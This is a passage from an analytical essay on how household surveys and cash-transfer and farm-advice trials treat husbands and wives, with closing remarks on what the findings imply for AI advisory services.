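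Average reported household income differed little between couples interviewed together and applicants interviewed alone. In Uganda, couples reported $275 over four weeks, adjusted for local prices, and applicants alone reported $11 less. In Paraguay, couples reported $1,057, and applicants alone reported $35 less. Neither difference was statistically significant.

When enumerators interviewed husbands and wives from 547 Ugandan couples separately, spouses often gave very different figures for their household's income. But neither sex consistently gave the higher figure, so the differences averaged close to zero.

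Errors also offset each other within a single interview. All the applicants in Paraguay were women. When interviewed alone, they reported their own income as $53 higher, and their husbands' as $69 lower, than couples did in joint interviews. Those differences are large for anyone studying what women earn, but together they lower the couple's reported income by only $16.

The experiment could easily have missed a bias of 10 per cent, however, because it had only enough households to detect differences in average income of about 22 to 32 per cent in Uganda and 17 to 25 per cent in Paraguay. Fiala and Masselus's data on food consumption, collected only in Uganda, were more precise. Separate interviews gave a figure 6.7 per cent lower than joint ones. In the published version, *Whom to ask?*, Masselus and Fiala (2024) still find that averages do not depend on who answers. They add that in Uganda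 the discrepancies between spouses depend on the gender of the respondent or of the person who received the income.

A single respondent is therefore adequate for estimating a region's average household income, or for testing whether a loan programme raised it. But researchers need to choose respondents the same way in villages with and without the programme. If the loans kept husbands busy and more wives answered as a result, a change in respondents could look like a change in earnings. Interviewing one person is also the cheapest option. Joint interviews cost 13 to 14 per cent more per household, and separate interviews cost 33 per cent more.

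The same data can be unsuitable for decisions about a particular household. Suppose one husband reports a household income of 300 and his wife reports 200, while next door the husband reports 200 and the wife 300. The average is 250 whether the enumerator asks both husbands or both wives. But an aid programme for households with incomes below 250 would accept the second family if the husbands answered and the first if the wives did. Fiala and Masselus warn that disagreement between spouses may be a problem when agencies use household data to choose who gets aid.

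### Choosing an adult at random

Interviewing every adult is expensive, and interviewing only the head gives a skewed sample. In *The Impact of Respondent Selection on Dietary Diversity and Quality Measurement*, Ambel, Brubaker and colleagues examine the compromise of picking one adult at random from each household. They used surveys from Ethiopia and Nigeria in which enumerators had tried to ask several members of each household what they ate the day before, so they could work out what the results would have been with only one respondent per household.

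In Ethiopia, Ambel and colleagues compared each way of choosing a respondent with all the adults who had answered for themselves, giving extra weight to the kinds of people enumerators seldom found at home. Household heads were on average 30 per cent older than adults in general, and only 23 per cent were women, compared with 55 per cent of all adults. The researchers added up the statistically significant differences across a long list of traits such as age, schooling and work. The total was 339 for heads, 54 for one adult drawn at random with no substitutes, and 19 when the enumerator could draw another adult if the first was out. These totals mix different units, so they are useful mainly for ranking the methods.

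Reported diets depended much less on who answered. Adults in Ethiopia had eaten from three of ten food groups on average, and the average for household heads differed by less than 0.5 per cent, probably because household members share many meals. Including proxy answers lowered the average by 2 to 3 per cent, perhaps because proxies do not always know what someone ate away from home, but it made no clear difference for women aged 15 to 49.

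Random selection required 4,792 interviews in Ethiopia, 45 per cent fewer than the 8,665 needed to cover all adults. It reduces spending by a smaller percentage, because much of the cost is for reaching the household and completing the main questionnaire. Kilic and colleagues estimate that a survey in Tanzania cost $334 per household, plus $52 for each adult interviewed individually. At those prices, interviewing one adult instead of three would cut the cost per household from $490 to $386, or by about a fifth. Random selection saves nothing compared with interviewing the head, and may cost more if the enumerator has to return for the selected adult.

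Choosing a respondent at random gives a fair picture of the population, but it still provides only one person's account of each household, so it cannot show whether a couple agree. On the invented farm, it might well select the husband again. A farm service would do better to ask who manages the maize plot and then speak to that person.

### What these errors do to a model

A model that predicts facts about people usually learns from examples labeled with the answer. If the examples come from a household survey, the label is whatever the respondent said. A model trained on the standard Malawi survey to predict who owns a parcel would therefore learn to predict whom the most knowledgeable household member names as the owner.

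If respondents overstate income as often and as much as they understate it, for reasons unrelated to anything the model uses, their errors average out across similar households. A larger sample then brings the model's predictions closer to the true average.

More data does not correct errors that tend to go in the same direction. Suppose the private interviews in Malawi are closer to the truth, so that about 18 per cent of men are sole owners. The standard survey, with around 10,000 men, gives 27 per cent. In a simple random sample of that size, chance would usually move the figure by less than one percentage point. A survey ten times as large would reduce this chance error, but its estimate would still be about 9 points too high. Testing the model on records held back from the same survey would not reveal the problem, because their labels contain the same error.

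Errors in a model's inputs, the facts it predicts from, can do damage even when they are random. Suppose that a woman's right to bequeath a parcel raises the chance that the family will manure it by an amount β, but the data contain only what a proxy said about her right. If the proxy's mistakes have nothing to do with manuring, the analyst will find an average effect of

β × (p₁ − p₀).

Here p₁ is the share of women recorded as having the right who really have it, and p₀ is the share of women recorded as not having the right who really do have it. With perfect records, p₁ is 1, p₀ is 0 and the analyst finds β. If p₁ is 0.7 and p₀ is 0.4, a true effect of 16 percentage points shrinks to about 5. Collecting more records will not restore the effect, because the formula does not depend on the number of records.

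In *Investment Impacts of Gendered Land Rights in Customary Tenure Systems*, Deininger, Xia and colleagues (2022) found a gap of this kind between the two Malawi surveys. In the private interviews, a woman's right to bequeath a parcel was associated with a 16-point increase in the use of manure, against an average of 23 per cent. The standard survey had more than six times as many observations, so its estimate should have been more precise, but it was indistinguishable from zero. In that survey, women's bequest rights even appeared to reduce the planting of cash crops.

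The result from the smaller survey could be partly due to chance, but Deininger and colleagues suspect that respondents in the standard survey did not know who held which rights, or chose not to say. When they kept only the parcels whose respondent claimed to be an owner or co-owner, the effect on manure did not reappear. This restriction removed the obvious proxies, but an owner can still leave out a co-owner or claim rights he does not have.

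## Experiments on which member receives the money

If a husband and wife pool their income, as the unitary model predicts, a government can pay a benefit to either of them and the family will use it in the same way. Researchers test this by comparing families that get the same sum through different spouses. Let Y be some household outcome, such as the share of the budget that goes to food, and let F equal 1 if the wife receives the money and 0 if the husband does. The researcher estimates

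Y = α + δF + ε,

where α is the average outcome when the husband receives the money and ε covers everything else that affects Y. Income pooling predicts that δ, the effect of paying the wife instead, is zero.

Testing whether it matters which spouse receives the money requires comparing families that are otherwise alike. Almås, Somville and Vandewalle (2020) recount in *The Effect of Gender-Targeted Transfers* that economists in the 1990s found households in Brazil, France and Côte d'Ivoire spent differently when the wife had a larger share of the income. But wives who earn more may also have more schooling, or husbands who share their views, and either could explain the difference in spending. Better evidence comes from reforms and lotteries that determine which spouse gets the money.

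### Two British reforms

Child Benefit replaced Britain's family allowances and child tax allowances in stages between 1977 and 1979, according to the House of Commons Library (1998). A tax allowance mostly raised the father's take-home pay, whereas Child Benefit usually goes to the mother. Lundberg and Pollak, with Terence Wales, compared family spending before and after the change. They found that spending shifted from men's clothing towards women's and children's, as Fisher describes in *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption* (2014). Clothing suits the test because an analyst can tell roughly who wears it. Ward-Batts later extended the analysis to other goods and found that families spent a larger share of their income on toys and pocket money and a smaller share on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff.

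The reform applied to all families with children, so the effect of anything else that changed in those years could be mistaken for its effect. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found that relative spending on women's clothing also rose among childless couples, whom the reform did not affect. With those couples as a comparison group, the shift among families with children was no longer statistically significant. Ward-Batts examined more goods and found no similar shifts among childless couples.

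The reform changed the amount of support as well as the recipient. Support for a taxpayer with one young child rose from £2.71 a week in April 1977 to £4.00 two years later, at constant prices, according to figures in UK Parliament's *Child benefits and allowances*. The British result is suggestive but less certain than its fame implies.

Fisher studied a second reform, in 2003. Until then, employers usually paid a tax credit for low-income families along with the main earner's wages. The average award was about £81 a week, and the main earner in a couple receiving it earned about £201 a week before tax. The government then split the credit and paid the part for children to the partner who was their main carer. Fisher compared low-income families with middle-income families, whom the change hardly affected.

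Spending on broad categories did not change. Within them, couples spent more on toys, games and musical instruments, and less on gambling. They also spent more on the home and less on holidays. Children enjoy holidays too, so Fisher could not say whether the children were better off overall. Someone who looked only at the broad categories would have concluded that these couples pooled their income.

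### Pensions in South Africa

In the early 1990s the South African government expanded its old-age pension for black citizens. Duflo (2003), in *Grandmothers and Granddaughters*, notes that by 1993 the pension was about twice the median income per person in rural areas, and that more than a quarter of black children under five lived with someone who received it. Pensions paid to women greatly improved girls' weight for their height and height for their age, two standard measures of nutrition, but had little effect on boys. Duflo found no similar effect on girls or boys when the pension was paid to men.

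These payments were large and lasting, and the outcome was a physical measurement of children rather than household spending. But age and sex determined who qualified, and families could respond by changing who lived together. Hamoudi and Thomas, in *Endogenous Coresidence and Program Incidence*, found that pensioners were more likely to live with adults who were shorter and had less schooling. The pension cannot have changed the height or schooling of grown adults, so it must have changed who lived together. If children moved as well, some of the difference Duflo measured could reflect which girls lived with a grandmother. But those moves could explain the whole pattern only if they differed between girls and boys, and between grandmothers' and grandfathers' homes.

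### Choosing the recipient by lot

Random assignment avoids most of these doubts. North Macedonia offered cash to poor households on condition that their children attended secondary school, and the programme randomly assigned each municipality to pay either mothers or fathers. The study covered 852 households between 2013 and 2015, according to *The Impact of Gender-Targeted Cash Transfers in North Macedonia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. Armand, Attanasio and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of gender-targeted conditional cash transfers on household expenditures*, found that paying mothers raised food's share of spending by 4 to 5 percentage points. It also led to a more nutritious diet among families that spent little on food.

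Almås and colleagues ran a similar test in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh, without conditions on how families used the money. They chose either a man or a woman at random in each of 531 households and paid that person 150 rupees, about $2, after each of up to 17 weekly interviews. Each payment was close to a day's wage on the government's rural employment scheme and about half of what households spent on food in a week. The interviews covered 195 consumption items as well as income and savings.

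Total spending, saving, income and the nutritional content of the food were about the same whichever spouse received the money. The food share was 1.1 percentage points higher when women received it, with a standard error of 1.1, so the data are compatible with effects from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 3. That range excludes the effect in North Macedonia, which suggests that the two populations or programmes differ.

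Almås and colleagues found that women who received the money had more say in decisions. The researchers scored each decision as 1 if the wife made it alone, 0.5 if she shared it and 0 if she had no part. Women who received the money scored 0.07 to 0.15 higher on each of the eight subjects, from buying food to choosing where to save.

However, only the recipient answered these questions, so the comparison is between women's accounts of their marriages and men's. Across all subjects, women's answers imply an average score of about 0.45 before the payments and 0.48 at the end, while men's imply 0.30 and 0.34. The gap was already about 0.15 before the payments, and it did not grow. Almås and colleagues adjusted for the earlier answers and acknowledged a possible reporting bias. But if a person's earlier answers only loosely predict the later ones, the adjustment removes only part of any lasting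 difference in how men and women answer.

The spending data offer some further support. Households bought hair oil, lotion or perfume in 31 per cent of weeks when the man received the money and about 41 per cent when the woman did. Some of that difference may also arise because husbands did not know what their wives had bought.

### Two trials that found little difference

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave poor rural households at least $404 each, with either the husband or the wife chosen at random to receive it. Haushofer and Shapiro (2013) designed the trial partly to learn whether families pool their income. The transfers raised average monthly consumption from $158 to $193, adjusted for local prices, and paying the wife rather than the husband made no significant difference.

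This result is weaker evidence about pooling than it seems. Almås and colleagues point out that the estimated effect of the recipient's sex on spending was $2, with a standard error of about $10, so a difference of $15 in either direction remains possible. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about $29 or more, and $29 is nearly as much as the $35 that the whole programme added to consumption.

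A larger experiment in Morocco gave parents in poor rural communities a small sum that the government described as support for education. Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues (2015), in *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?*, found large gains in school participation even though payment did not depend on attendance. Paying mothers instead of fathers made almost no difference, and neither did requiring attendance. Parents also came to see schooling as a better investment, which the researchers consider a likely reason for the gains. If the label changed what both parents wanted for their children, either parent would have used the money similarly. The trial is good evidence about labelled school grants, but not about what those couples would do with money that had no stated purpose.

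### Equal incomes, different owners

A recent trial in Malawi varied which spouse received a much larger package. The charity Concern Worldwide gave poor married couples business training, coaching, help with saving, twelve monthly payments and a grant to start a business. The cash came to about $1,060, adjusted for local prices. The main participant was the wife in some villages and the husband in others. In a third group, the wife was the main participant and the couple also attended twelve sessions on budgeting, making decisions and sharing work.

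Concern Worldwide's *Impact of Gender Transformative Dialogue in the Graduation Programme* (2024, updated July 2026) reports results from 17 months after the programme ended. Household income and consumption did not depend on which spouse took part. But when the husband took part, households had more livestock and more valuable livestock, and his mental health was better. Bedi (2026), in *Long-Term Effects of Gender-Targeted Economic Inclusion and Couples' Cooperation Training*, summarises this as benefits shifting towards men while household totals stayed the same.

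*What Aggregate Measures Conceal* (Avard, Bedi and colleagues, 2026) looked at 2,934 wives in the same trial five months after the programme. The table gives the effects on the wives, in standard deviations, compared with households outside the programme. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large between the two groups if it made no difference which spouse received the money.

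| Outcome for the wife | Wife took part | Husband took part | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of money and productive assets | +0.52 | +0.42 | 0.19 |
| Say over all decisions | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| Say over financial decisions | +0.14 | +0.13 | 0.95 |
| Say over productive decisions | −0.03 | −0.17 | 0.10 |

When the husband took part, his wife lost influence over farming and business, the activities the programme was meant to support. The loss is statistically significant compared with households outside the programme, but the evidence from directly comparing payments to husbands with payments to wives is weaker. Avard and colleagues also treat results for individual types of decision as secondary to the overall index. Still, the loss is not visible in that index because it is averaged with a small gain in influence over financial decisions.

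The sessions for couples raised household income by 18 per cent compared with the programme for wives alone. Bedi attributes the gain to better coordination and a different division of work between the spouses. If so, these couples had been missing a chance to raise their joint income, which is hard to reconcile with the collective model's assumption that couples waste nothing. *Better Together?* reports that in Liberia, too, families invested more of a cash transfer when the couple first made a financial plan together.

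A trial in Uganda came closer to a pure test of income pooling, because it changed who controlled resources without adding any wealth. If households fully pooled their income, this change should have had no effect. Ambler, Jones and O'Sullivan (2026, *Increasing women's empowerment*) arranged for households to transfer some of their own sugarcane to the wife's control. The transfer increased her access to resources and her say in decisions, without harming the household's productivity or her husband's welfare.

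### Why the recipient may seem not to matter

In the collective model of the invented farm, the change in spending was the shift in bargaining weight multiplied by the gap in tastes, so δ will be small when either is small. If the couple's tastes for repairs were 0.8 and 0.2, a payment that lowered the husband's weight by 0.05 would cut the share spent on repairs by 3 percentage points. If their tastes were 0.55 and 0.45, the same payment would cut it by only half a point. The effect is zero if the payment does not change either spouse's power or if both want the same thing.

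A small or temporary payment may not change either spouse's power. The Indian payments lasted less than six months, which may be too short to change the habits of a long marriage. A husband can also reduce what he gives his wife by the same amount, as in Becker's model, or she may hand him the cash. In the Malawi interviews, wives whose husbands took part were the most likely to say that they had always consulted their husbands and still did, which a survey would record as a joint decision.

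Agreement and deference look the same in a household's accounts. If both parents want to spend a grant on schooling, either can receive it for both. But if the wife receives it and hands it to her husband because she feels she must, he decides how it is spent, even though she is the recorded recipient.

In *Measuring and Changing Control*, Armand, Almas and colleagues (2018) asked women in North Macedonia how much of a transfer they would give up to receive it themselves rather than have it go to their husbands. A woman who expected her family to pool the money would gain nothing by giving some up, so her willingness to do so suggests that she thinks it matters who receives it. Women whose municipality had offered the earlier payments to mothers showed, on average, more control over their households' resources.

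Low statistical power accounts for some of the null results. With a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, the Indian trial could reliably detect a change of about 3 points in the food share. Detecting a 1-point change with the same design would take nine or ten times as many households, roughly 5,000. Few trials that vary the recipient come near that size, and most split their samples further to test other features of a programme.

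### When the other spouse can see

These trials vary who receives the money, but not whether the other spouse knows about it. Ashraf, in *Spousal Control and Intra-Household Decision Making*, varied that knowledge in an experiment with 146 married couples on the Philippine island of Mindanao in 2005 and 2006. J-PAL summarises the experiment in *Spousal Control and Intra-Household Decision Making in the Philippines*. Husbands there customarily hand their earnings to their wives, who manage the budget, though many wives complain that they do not get all of the earnings.

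Each participant decided what to do with some money. When the choice was private, men put the money into their own accounts. When their wives would find out, men committed it to things for their own use. When the couple had to talk first, men put it into their wives' accounts. The man received the money in all three cases, which differed only in what his wife knew or whether the couple talked first.

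The second result is the most surprising, because one might expect a husband to be more generous when he knew his wife would find out. A likely explanation is that she could claim money in his account once she knew about it, but could not claim what he had already spent. If so, some men who would have preferred to save bought something instead to keep control of the money.

Women on average did not respond in this way. But women whose husbands controlled the savings behaved as the men did, and men whose wives controlled the savings responded more strongly than other men. Ashraf concluded that the behaviour depended more on who controls the money than on gender. In another country, or in a family with different habits, the wife might hide money instead.

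Research in Nigeria found that wives often left a choice to their husbands even when doing so cost them money, while men rarely did the same for their wives. *Cash transfers and agency*, from Stanford University's research centre CDDRL, reports that earlier cash transfers made women more willing to decide for themselves, but only when their husbands could not see them do so. An agency that pays a wife and then sends a notice to the household's shared phone may undo part of the payment's intended effect.

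### How often one beneficiary is the wrong assumption

Five of these randomised trials, in North Macedonia, India, Kenya, Morocco and Malawi, gave comparable households the same support through either the husband or the wife. The choice of recipient clearly changed how households divided their spending between food and other things only in North Macedonia. The Kenyan estimate is too imprecise to show whether the choice mattered, and the Moroccan one concerns a purpose that both parents may have shared. The Indian trial provides the best evidence that household totals can stay the same whoever receives the support. The Malawian trial shows that ownership and influence within the family can differ even when the totals are equal.

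These five trials suggest that an agency can often treat the household as one beneficiary when predicting total income or spending on a shared purpose, although five trials from different countries cannot establish how often this approach fails in general. It becomes risky when the programme aims to help a particular member, when the support creates an asset that one person will control, or when spouses want to use the money differently and can hide it from each other. Large, lasting payments probably add to the risk, as the South African pensions suggest, but no trial here varied the payment size enough to isolate that effect.

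Local custom probably matters too. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments in advance, lists a trial of which household member receives payments from Ethiopia's rural safety net, with a planned end date of June 2026. According to its entry, existing results diverge, and context and gender norms may partly explain the difference.

Always paying the wife would not solve the problem either. Hsu, Hussam and colleagues (2024), in *The Household at Work*, randomly offered paid work to the husband or the wife in 2,513 households in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. The men and women who worked gained similar psychological benefits, but the rest of the household fared significantly better when the husband had the job.

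## Experiments on whether advice passes between spouses

An adviser's message to one member of a household helps the others only if the recipient passes it on and the person who makes the decision takes it as seriously as if it had come to them directly. On the invented farm, the son might forget to mention the armyworm warning, or his mother might hear it from him and think little of it.

Losses at these two steps multiply. Suppose recipients pass on a share c of their messages, and their relatives give a relayed message a fraction w of the weight they would give it if they received it directly. Relayed advice then has c × w times the effect of direct advice, or a quarter of the effect if c and w are both 0.5.

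Lecoutere, Spielman and Van Campenhout (2023), in *Empowering women through targeting information or role models*, point out that most farm-advice programmes contact the male head of the household and assume that he freely passes the information on to his wife. They argue that this assumption holds only if the spouses want the same things, share what they have and cooperate fully.

### A guessing game in Chennai

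Spouses in the Philippine savings experiment had a reason to keep things from each other. In *Learning in the Household*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) studied how well couples share information when they have no such reason. In 2019 they invited 400 married couples from low- and middle-income neighbourhoods to a laboratory in Chennai, India.

The couples played five rounds of a guessing game. In each round an urn held 20 balls, of which between 4 and 16 were red, with every number in that range equally likely. Players drew 1, 5 or 9 balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and then guessed how many of the 20 were red.

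In one round each spouse played alone, drawing a set of balls and guessing, then drawing a second set and guessing again. In two other rounds each spouse drew only one set and made a guess, both in private. The couple then talked face to face for as long as they liked and agreed on a joint guess. Afterwards each made a final guess that the other never saw. The last two rounds were the same, except that before the conversation the experimenter told each spouse either exactly what the other had drawn, or what the other had guessed and from how many draws.

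At the end, the researchers picked one of the couple's guesses at random. They paid 210 rupees for an exact guess and 30 rupees less for each ball it was off by, and split the money equally between the spouses no matter who had made the guess. Participants earned about 357 rupees on an average day, so a husband who ignored his wife's draws gave up a noticeable sum of his own money.

To measure how much each spouse used the other's information, Conlon and colleagues estimated

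G = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃TS₂ + ε.

G is a player's private guess, and S₁ and S₂ are the number of red balls minus white balls in the first and second sets. T equals 1 if the player's partner drew the second set and 0 if the player did. So β₂ is how far the guess moves for each extra red ball the player drew, and β₃ is how much that changes when the partner drew it. If couples share information perfectly, β₃ is zero.

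The table gives these weights, averaged over all rounds with a partner. The last two rows come from a parallel experiment, in which 500 adults from the same neighbourhoods played the game with strangers.

| Who guessed | Weight on own second set | Weight on partner's set | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands | 0.54 | 0.29 | 46% |
| Wives | 0.49 | 0.44 | 10% |
| Men paired with a stranger | 0.57 | 0.25 | 56% |
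| Women paired with a stranger | 0.52 | 0.27 | 48% |

Husbands responded 46 per cent less to balls their wives had drawn than to balls they had drawn themselves. Wives responded 10 per cent less to balls their husbands had drawn than to their own. This smaller reduction could easily be chance, although the margin of error also allows a reduction of about a third.

Poor communication does not explain the husbands' behaviour. When the experimenter reported the wife's draws to the husband, he discounted them by 83 per cent. The comparable figure for rounds with only a conversation is 60 per cent, which, unlike the 46 per cent, is also adjusted for the order of the rounds. The increase from 60 to 83 per cent may be due to chance. The husbands' neglect also cost the couples money. An extra draw by the wife improved the expected earnings from her husband's guesses by 85 per cent less than an extra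 draw of his own.

Joint guesses gave equal weight to both spouses' draws but still did not use everything the couple knew, since they responded more to both sets when the experimenter had reported the draws. Only half of the participants repeated the joint guess when they guessed again in private, so a husband who agrees to a plan with his wife may still follow his own view in the field.

### Why husbands and wives differed

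Husbands treated their wives' draws much as men treated a stranger's. But wives gave their husbands' draws far more weight than women gave to draws by strangers, including male strangers.

Discounting other people's information seems to be common. In Conlon, Mani and colleagues' (2026) *Not Learning from Others*, participants in Chennai gave a partner's draws 41 per cent less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched the balls come out. Among 4,489 people in Britain and the United States who played online, the discount was 17 per cent. It fell to 4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, when players no longer clicked a button to produce their "own" draws. People may favour information they acted to get. Most players did not notice that they were discounting, and those who said they had treated both sets of draws alike still discounted their partner's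 by 15 per cent.

Skill does not explain why wives behaved differently. Husbands and wives did equally well when they played alone, and husbands correctly believed that their wives were as good as they were. Wives wrongly thought their husbands were better, though they did not think this of men in general. Even if husbands had been better, a ball they drew would have given no more information than one their wives drew.

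Conlon and colleagues suggest that marriage itself is the cause, perhaps through a norm that wives defer to their husbands. In couples where the husband made more of the decisions at home, both spouses gave his draws relatively more weight after a conversation. This is only a correlation, and it did not appear when the experimenter reported the draws. If the explanation is right, deference helped the wives guess more accurately by offsetting a bias that other players showed.

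The topic may also matter. Conlon and colleagues report that Priyoma Mustafi found imperfect sharing in the same task in 2024, but better sharing on topics that people associate with men or with women. A husband who ignores his wife's view of an urn might listen to her about a crop that everyone regards as hers.

### News about income rank in Germany

Fehr, Mollerstrom and Perez-Truglia (2022), in *Listen to Her*, studied how couples share information in everyday life. In 2017 interviewers for a national survey in Germany met each adult in a household privately and asked where the household's income ranked, both in Germany and in the world, on a scale from 0 to 100. They told a random half of the respondents the correct answers, so in some couples both spouses learned them, in some only one did, and in others neither did. The interviewers did not encourage anyone to share the answers, and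 a year later they asked everyone again.

The main analysis covers 989 people who lived alone or with a partner of the other sex. Fehr and colleagues estimated a learning rate, roughly the share of a person's original error that the news had corrected a year later. For people who got the news directly, the rate was 0.22 for women and 0.16 for men, a difference that could be due to chance. For people whose spouse alone got the news, the rate was 0.19 for wives and −0.01 for husbands.

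Suppose a couple's true rank is 60 and both spouses believe it is 40. If the interviewer tells only the husband the true rank, his wife's estimate a year later will be about 4 points higher than it would otherwise have been. If the interviewer tells only the wife, her husband's estimate will not change.

Husbands and wives were about equally likely to remember sharing the news, at 22 and 21 per cent. Men learned about as much from female interviewers as from male ones, so they were not simply ignoring women. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, husbands who earned less than their wives took in no more of their wives' news than other husbands did.

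The German result is less certain than these averages suggest. Within the margin of error, husbands' learning rate through their wives could be nearly 0.15, almost as high as when they heard the news directly. Relayed news also affected wives about as much as direct news, which is odd because only a fifth of husbands recalled passing it on. Many may have forgotten after a year, as Fehr and colleagues argue, but the study cannot show what the couples said to each other. The gap is in the same direction as in the Chennai experiment, even though the two countries have quite different gender norms. Fehr and colleagues also cite a trial on the risks of childbirth in which information passed from husbands to wives but not the reverse.

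### A farming video in Uganda

Lecoutere and colleagues tested the same assumption with farm advice. Their trial covered 3,330 maize-farming households in eastern Uganda, each led by a husband and one wife. In July and August 2017, field staff visited and played a ten-minute video on a tablet about how to raise maize yields. The advice covered seed, spacing, fertiliser, weeding and striga, a parasitic weed. The researchers randomly chose whether the husband watched alone, the wife watched alone, or they watched together. They also varied whether a male farmer, a female farmer or a farming couple gave the advice in the video.

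After the harvest, interviewers questioned husbands and wives separately. The table compares households in which only one spouse saw the video.

| Outcome | Only the husband watched | Only the wife watched |
|---|---|---|
| Husbands who knew the recommended spacing | 26% | 14% |
| Wives who knew the recommended spacing | 13% | 19% |
| Plots on which the husband alone decided how to fight striga | 30% | Just over 10% |
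| Plots on which the wife alone decided how to fight striga | 11% | 20% |
| Maize yield on plots the wife managed | 59 kg per acre | More than double |

The spouse who watched the video knew more, and most of that knowledge apparently did not reach the other spouse. Among those who had not watched, 14 per cent of husbands and 13 per cent of wives knew the right spacing. So the Ugandan figures, unlike those from Chennai and Germany, are not evidence that information passes more easily from husband to wife. But the comparison includes no households without the video, so it cannot show how many of these people already knew the right spacing.

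Wives who watched alone gained more control over decisions, but their overall adoption of the recommended practices did not clearly rise. They did more of the recommended weeding and striga control, and they used more urea fertiliser and hybrid seed, though few had used either before. They also spent about 1.4 more days preparing fields and 3.3 more days weeding over the season.

When couples watched together, the wife learned about as much as when she watched alone. Husbands made fewer decisions by themselves, but the drop was only about half as large as when the wife watched alone. Couples used more organic fertiliser by joint decision, and the share of plots on which they jointly adopted the recommended spacing rose by 2.7 percentage points. Yields did not rise on the plots they managed jointly, and wives lost the gain they had made on their own plots when they watched alone.

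The doubling of yields should be read with some caution. Lecoutere and colleagues cite other estimates of maize yields on Ugandan farms that range from 270 to 995 kg per acre, so 59 kg is extremely low. The average probably counts a household as zero if the wife managed no maize plot, so part of the increase may come from more wives managing a plot rather than better harvests on plots they already managed. The researchers also counted a plot as the wife's if she alone made at least three of five decisions about it. If a wife took over one of her husband's good plots, the figure for women would rise even if the plot produced no more maize than before.

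All of these outcomes except knowledge come from the wife's answers, even though interviewers also spoke to the husband. The trial therefore has the same single-respondent problem as the survey experiments. A wife who has just received a private lesson may call a decision her own when she would otherwise have called it joint. Random assignment does not remove this bias, because the video itself could cause it. Lecoutere and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the wife's answers best reflect what they wanted to measure. The knowledge results are stronger because each spouse took the test.

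### Farm programmes in Congo, Mozambique and Ethiopia

In *Agricultural extension in eastern DR Congo*, Lambrecht, Vanlauwe and Maertens (2014) studied a soil-fertility programme in South Kivu province. They surveyed 420 households rather than running a randomised trial, so families had chosen who took part in the programme. The table gives the percentage of participating households that had adopted each technique.

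| Who took part | Households | Mineral fertiliser | Improved legumes | Planting in rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only men | 36 | 21 | 73 | 29 |
| Only women | 20 | 5 | 49 | 44 |
| Both | 32 | 66 | 87 | 62 |

Households where both spouses took part had the highest adoption of all three techniques. Lambrecht and colleagues think women-only participation did little for fertiliser use because women had less access to cash and credit. Row planting mainly takes labour, and women already did most of the family's farm work.

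There is also weak evidence that advice stayed with the person who heard it. In households where only women took part, none of the three techniques was used on any of the 11 plots that men managed. Where only men took part, the same was true of the 7 plots that women managed.

But these groups are tiny, and the households differed in other ways. Households where only women joined the programme owned fewer goods and much less livestock than those where only men joined. Couples in which both spouses joined may also have been keener on new methods from the start. Lambrecht and colleagues adjusted for many such differences and still found that joint participation did best, but keenness is hard to measure.

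*Do Female Instructors Reduce Gender Bias in Diffusion of Sustainable Land Management* (Kondylis, Mueller and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in 200 communities in Mozambique. The researchers randomly chose some of the communities to have a woman trained to teach other women. In those communities, women's awareness of a technique called pit planting rose by 9 percentage points and their use of it by 5. The result shows that a female teacher can reach women whom the usual service misses, but not whether wives tell their husbands what they learn. In Uganda, putting a woman in the video had no clear overall effect.

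*Shifting spousal decision-making patterns* describes a randomised trial of 1,214 households in Ethiopia, in which a programme addressed the husband, the wife or both. Including both spouses raised farm productivity in the short run and the value of the family's small livestock in the long run. But the programme eased shortages of money as well as information, so its effects may not come from advice alone.

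### Who gains from each choice of recipient

Sending every household the same advice still affects the balance between spouses, because who benefits depends on which spouse receives it. In an experiment in Uganda that gave advice by video, husbands and wives each knew more and had more control when they watched alone than when only their spouse watched. Showing the video to both mainly increased joint adoption of the advice.

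Lecoutere and colleagues conclude that programmes meant to empower women should inform the wife alone, because she can use knowledge her husband lacks. Their summary for the website VoxDev, *Providing information to empower women in agriculture* (2020), recommends informing the couple together if the aim is more cooperation. The Congolese survey suggests informing both spouses if the aim is wider use of new techniques.

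These recommendations conflict because they serve different aims. If the wife's gain depends on her husband not knowing, an adviser that answers both spouses openly will not reproduce it. Some people will also object to a public service that deliberately keeps useful farm advice from one of the two people who run the farm. But the usual practice of telling only the husband keeps that advice from his wife, and most programmes do this for convenience without defending it.

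An AI service on the invented farm faces the same choice. If the ministry wants a larger harvest from the wife's plot, it should make sure she gets the advice herself. But if the advice involves buying fertiliser with money her husband controls, informing her alone may achieve little. A service that has only the son's phone number cannot make this choice deliberately.

### How far the results apply to AI advice

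The urn game is good evidence that relaying information accurately is not enough. Forwarding a chatbot's answer word for word would prevent the son from garbling it, but the husbands in Chennai discounted their wives' draws even when a neutral person reported them exactly. The size of the discount is unlikely to carry over to farm advice, because spouses know farming well, can check the advice against the crop, and could lose more than a few rupees from a bad decision.

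A wife who passes on a chatbot's answer is also sharing advice from outside the marriage, whereas the balls were information she had found herself. Her husband might trust the answer more for that reason, or less if he suspects that she asked a leading question. Conlon and colleagues' online result suggests another possibility, which none of these experiments tested. If people favour information that they took some action to get, a husband might give more weight to an answer he asked for than to the same answer on his wife's screen.

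The Ugandan video is closer to farm advice in practice, and the trial followed families through a whole season. But every household got a fixed message, which staff showed in private on a tablet they brought with them. A chatbot answers follow-up questions and keeps old answers on the phone, and anyone who picks up the phone can use it. These features could help advice spread, or they could let the person who holds the phone control it.

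The closest evidence on AI advice comes from medicine. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a trial that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot, which could influence treatment only through what they told or asked their physicians. Patients with access were less satisfied, found communication with their physicians less smooth and were less inclined to follow medical advice. The physicians' other patients had the same clinical outcomes whether or not their physician also saw patients with the chatbot, so the advice apparently did not spread to them. Spouses share a budget and have years to talk, but a wife who brings a chatbot's view to a husband who disagrees could meet similar friction.

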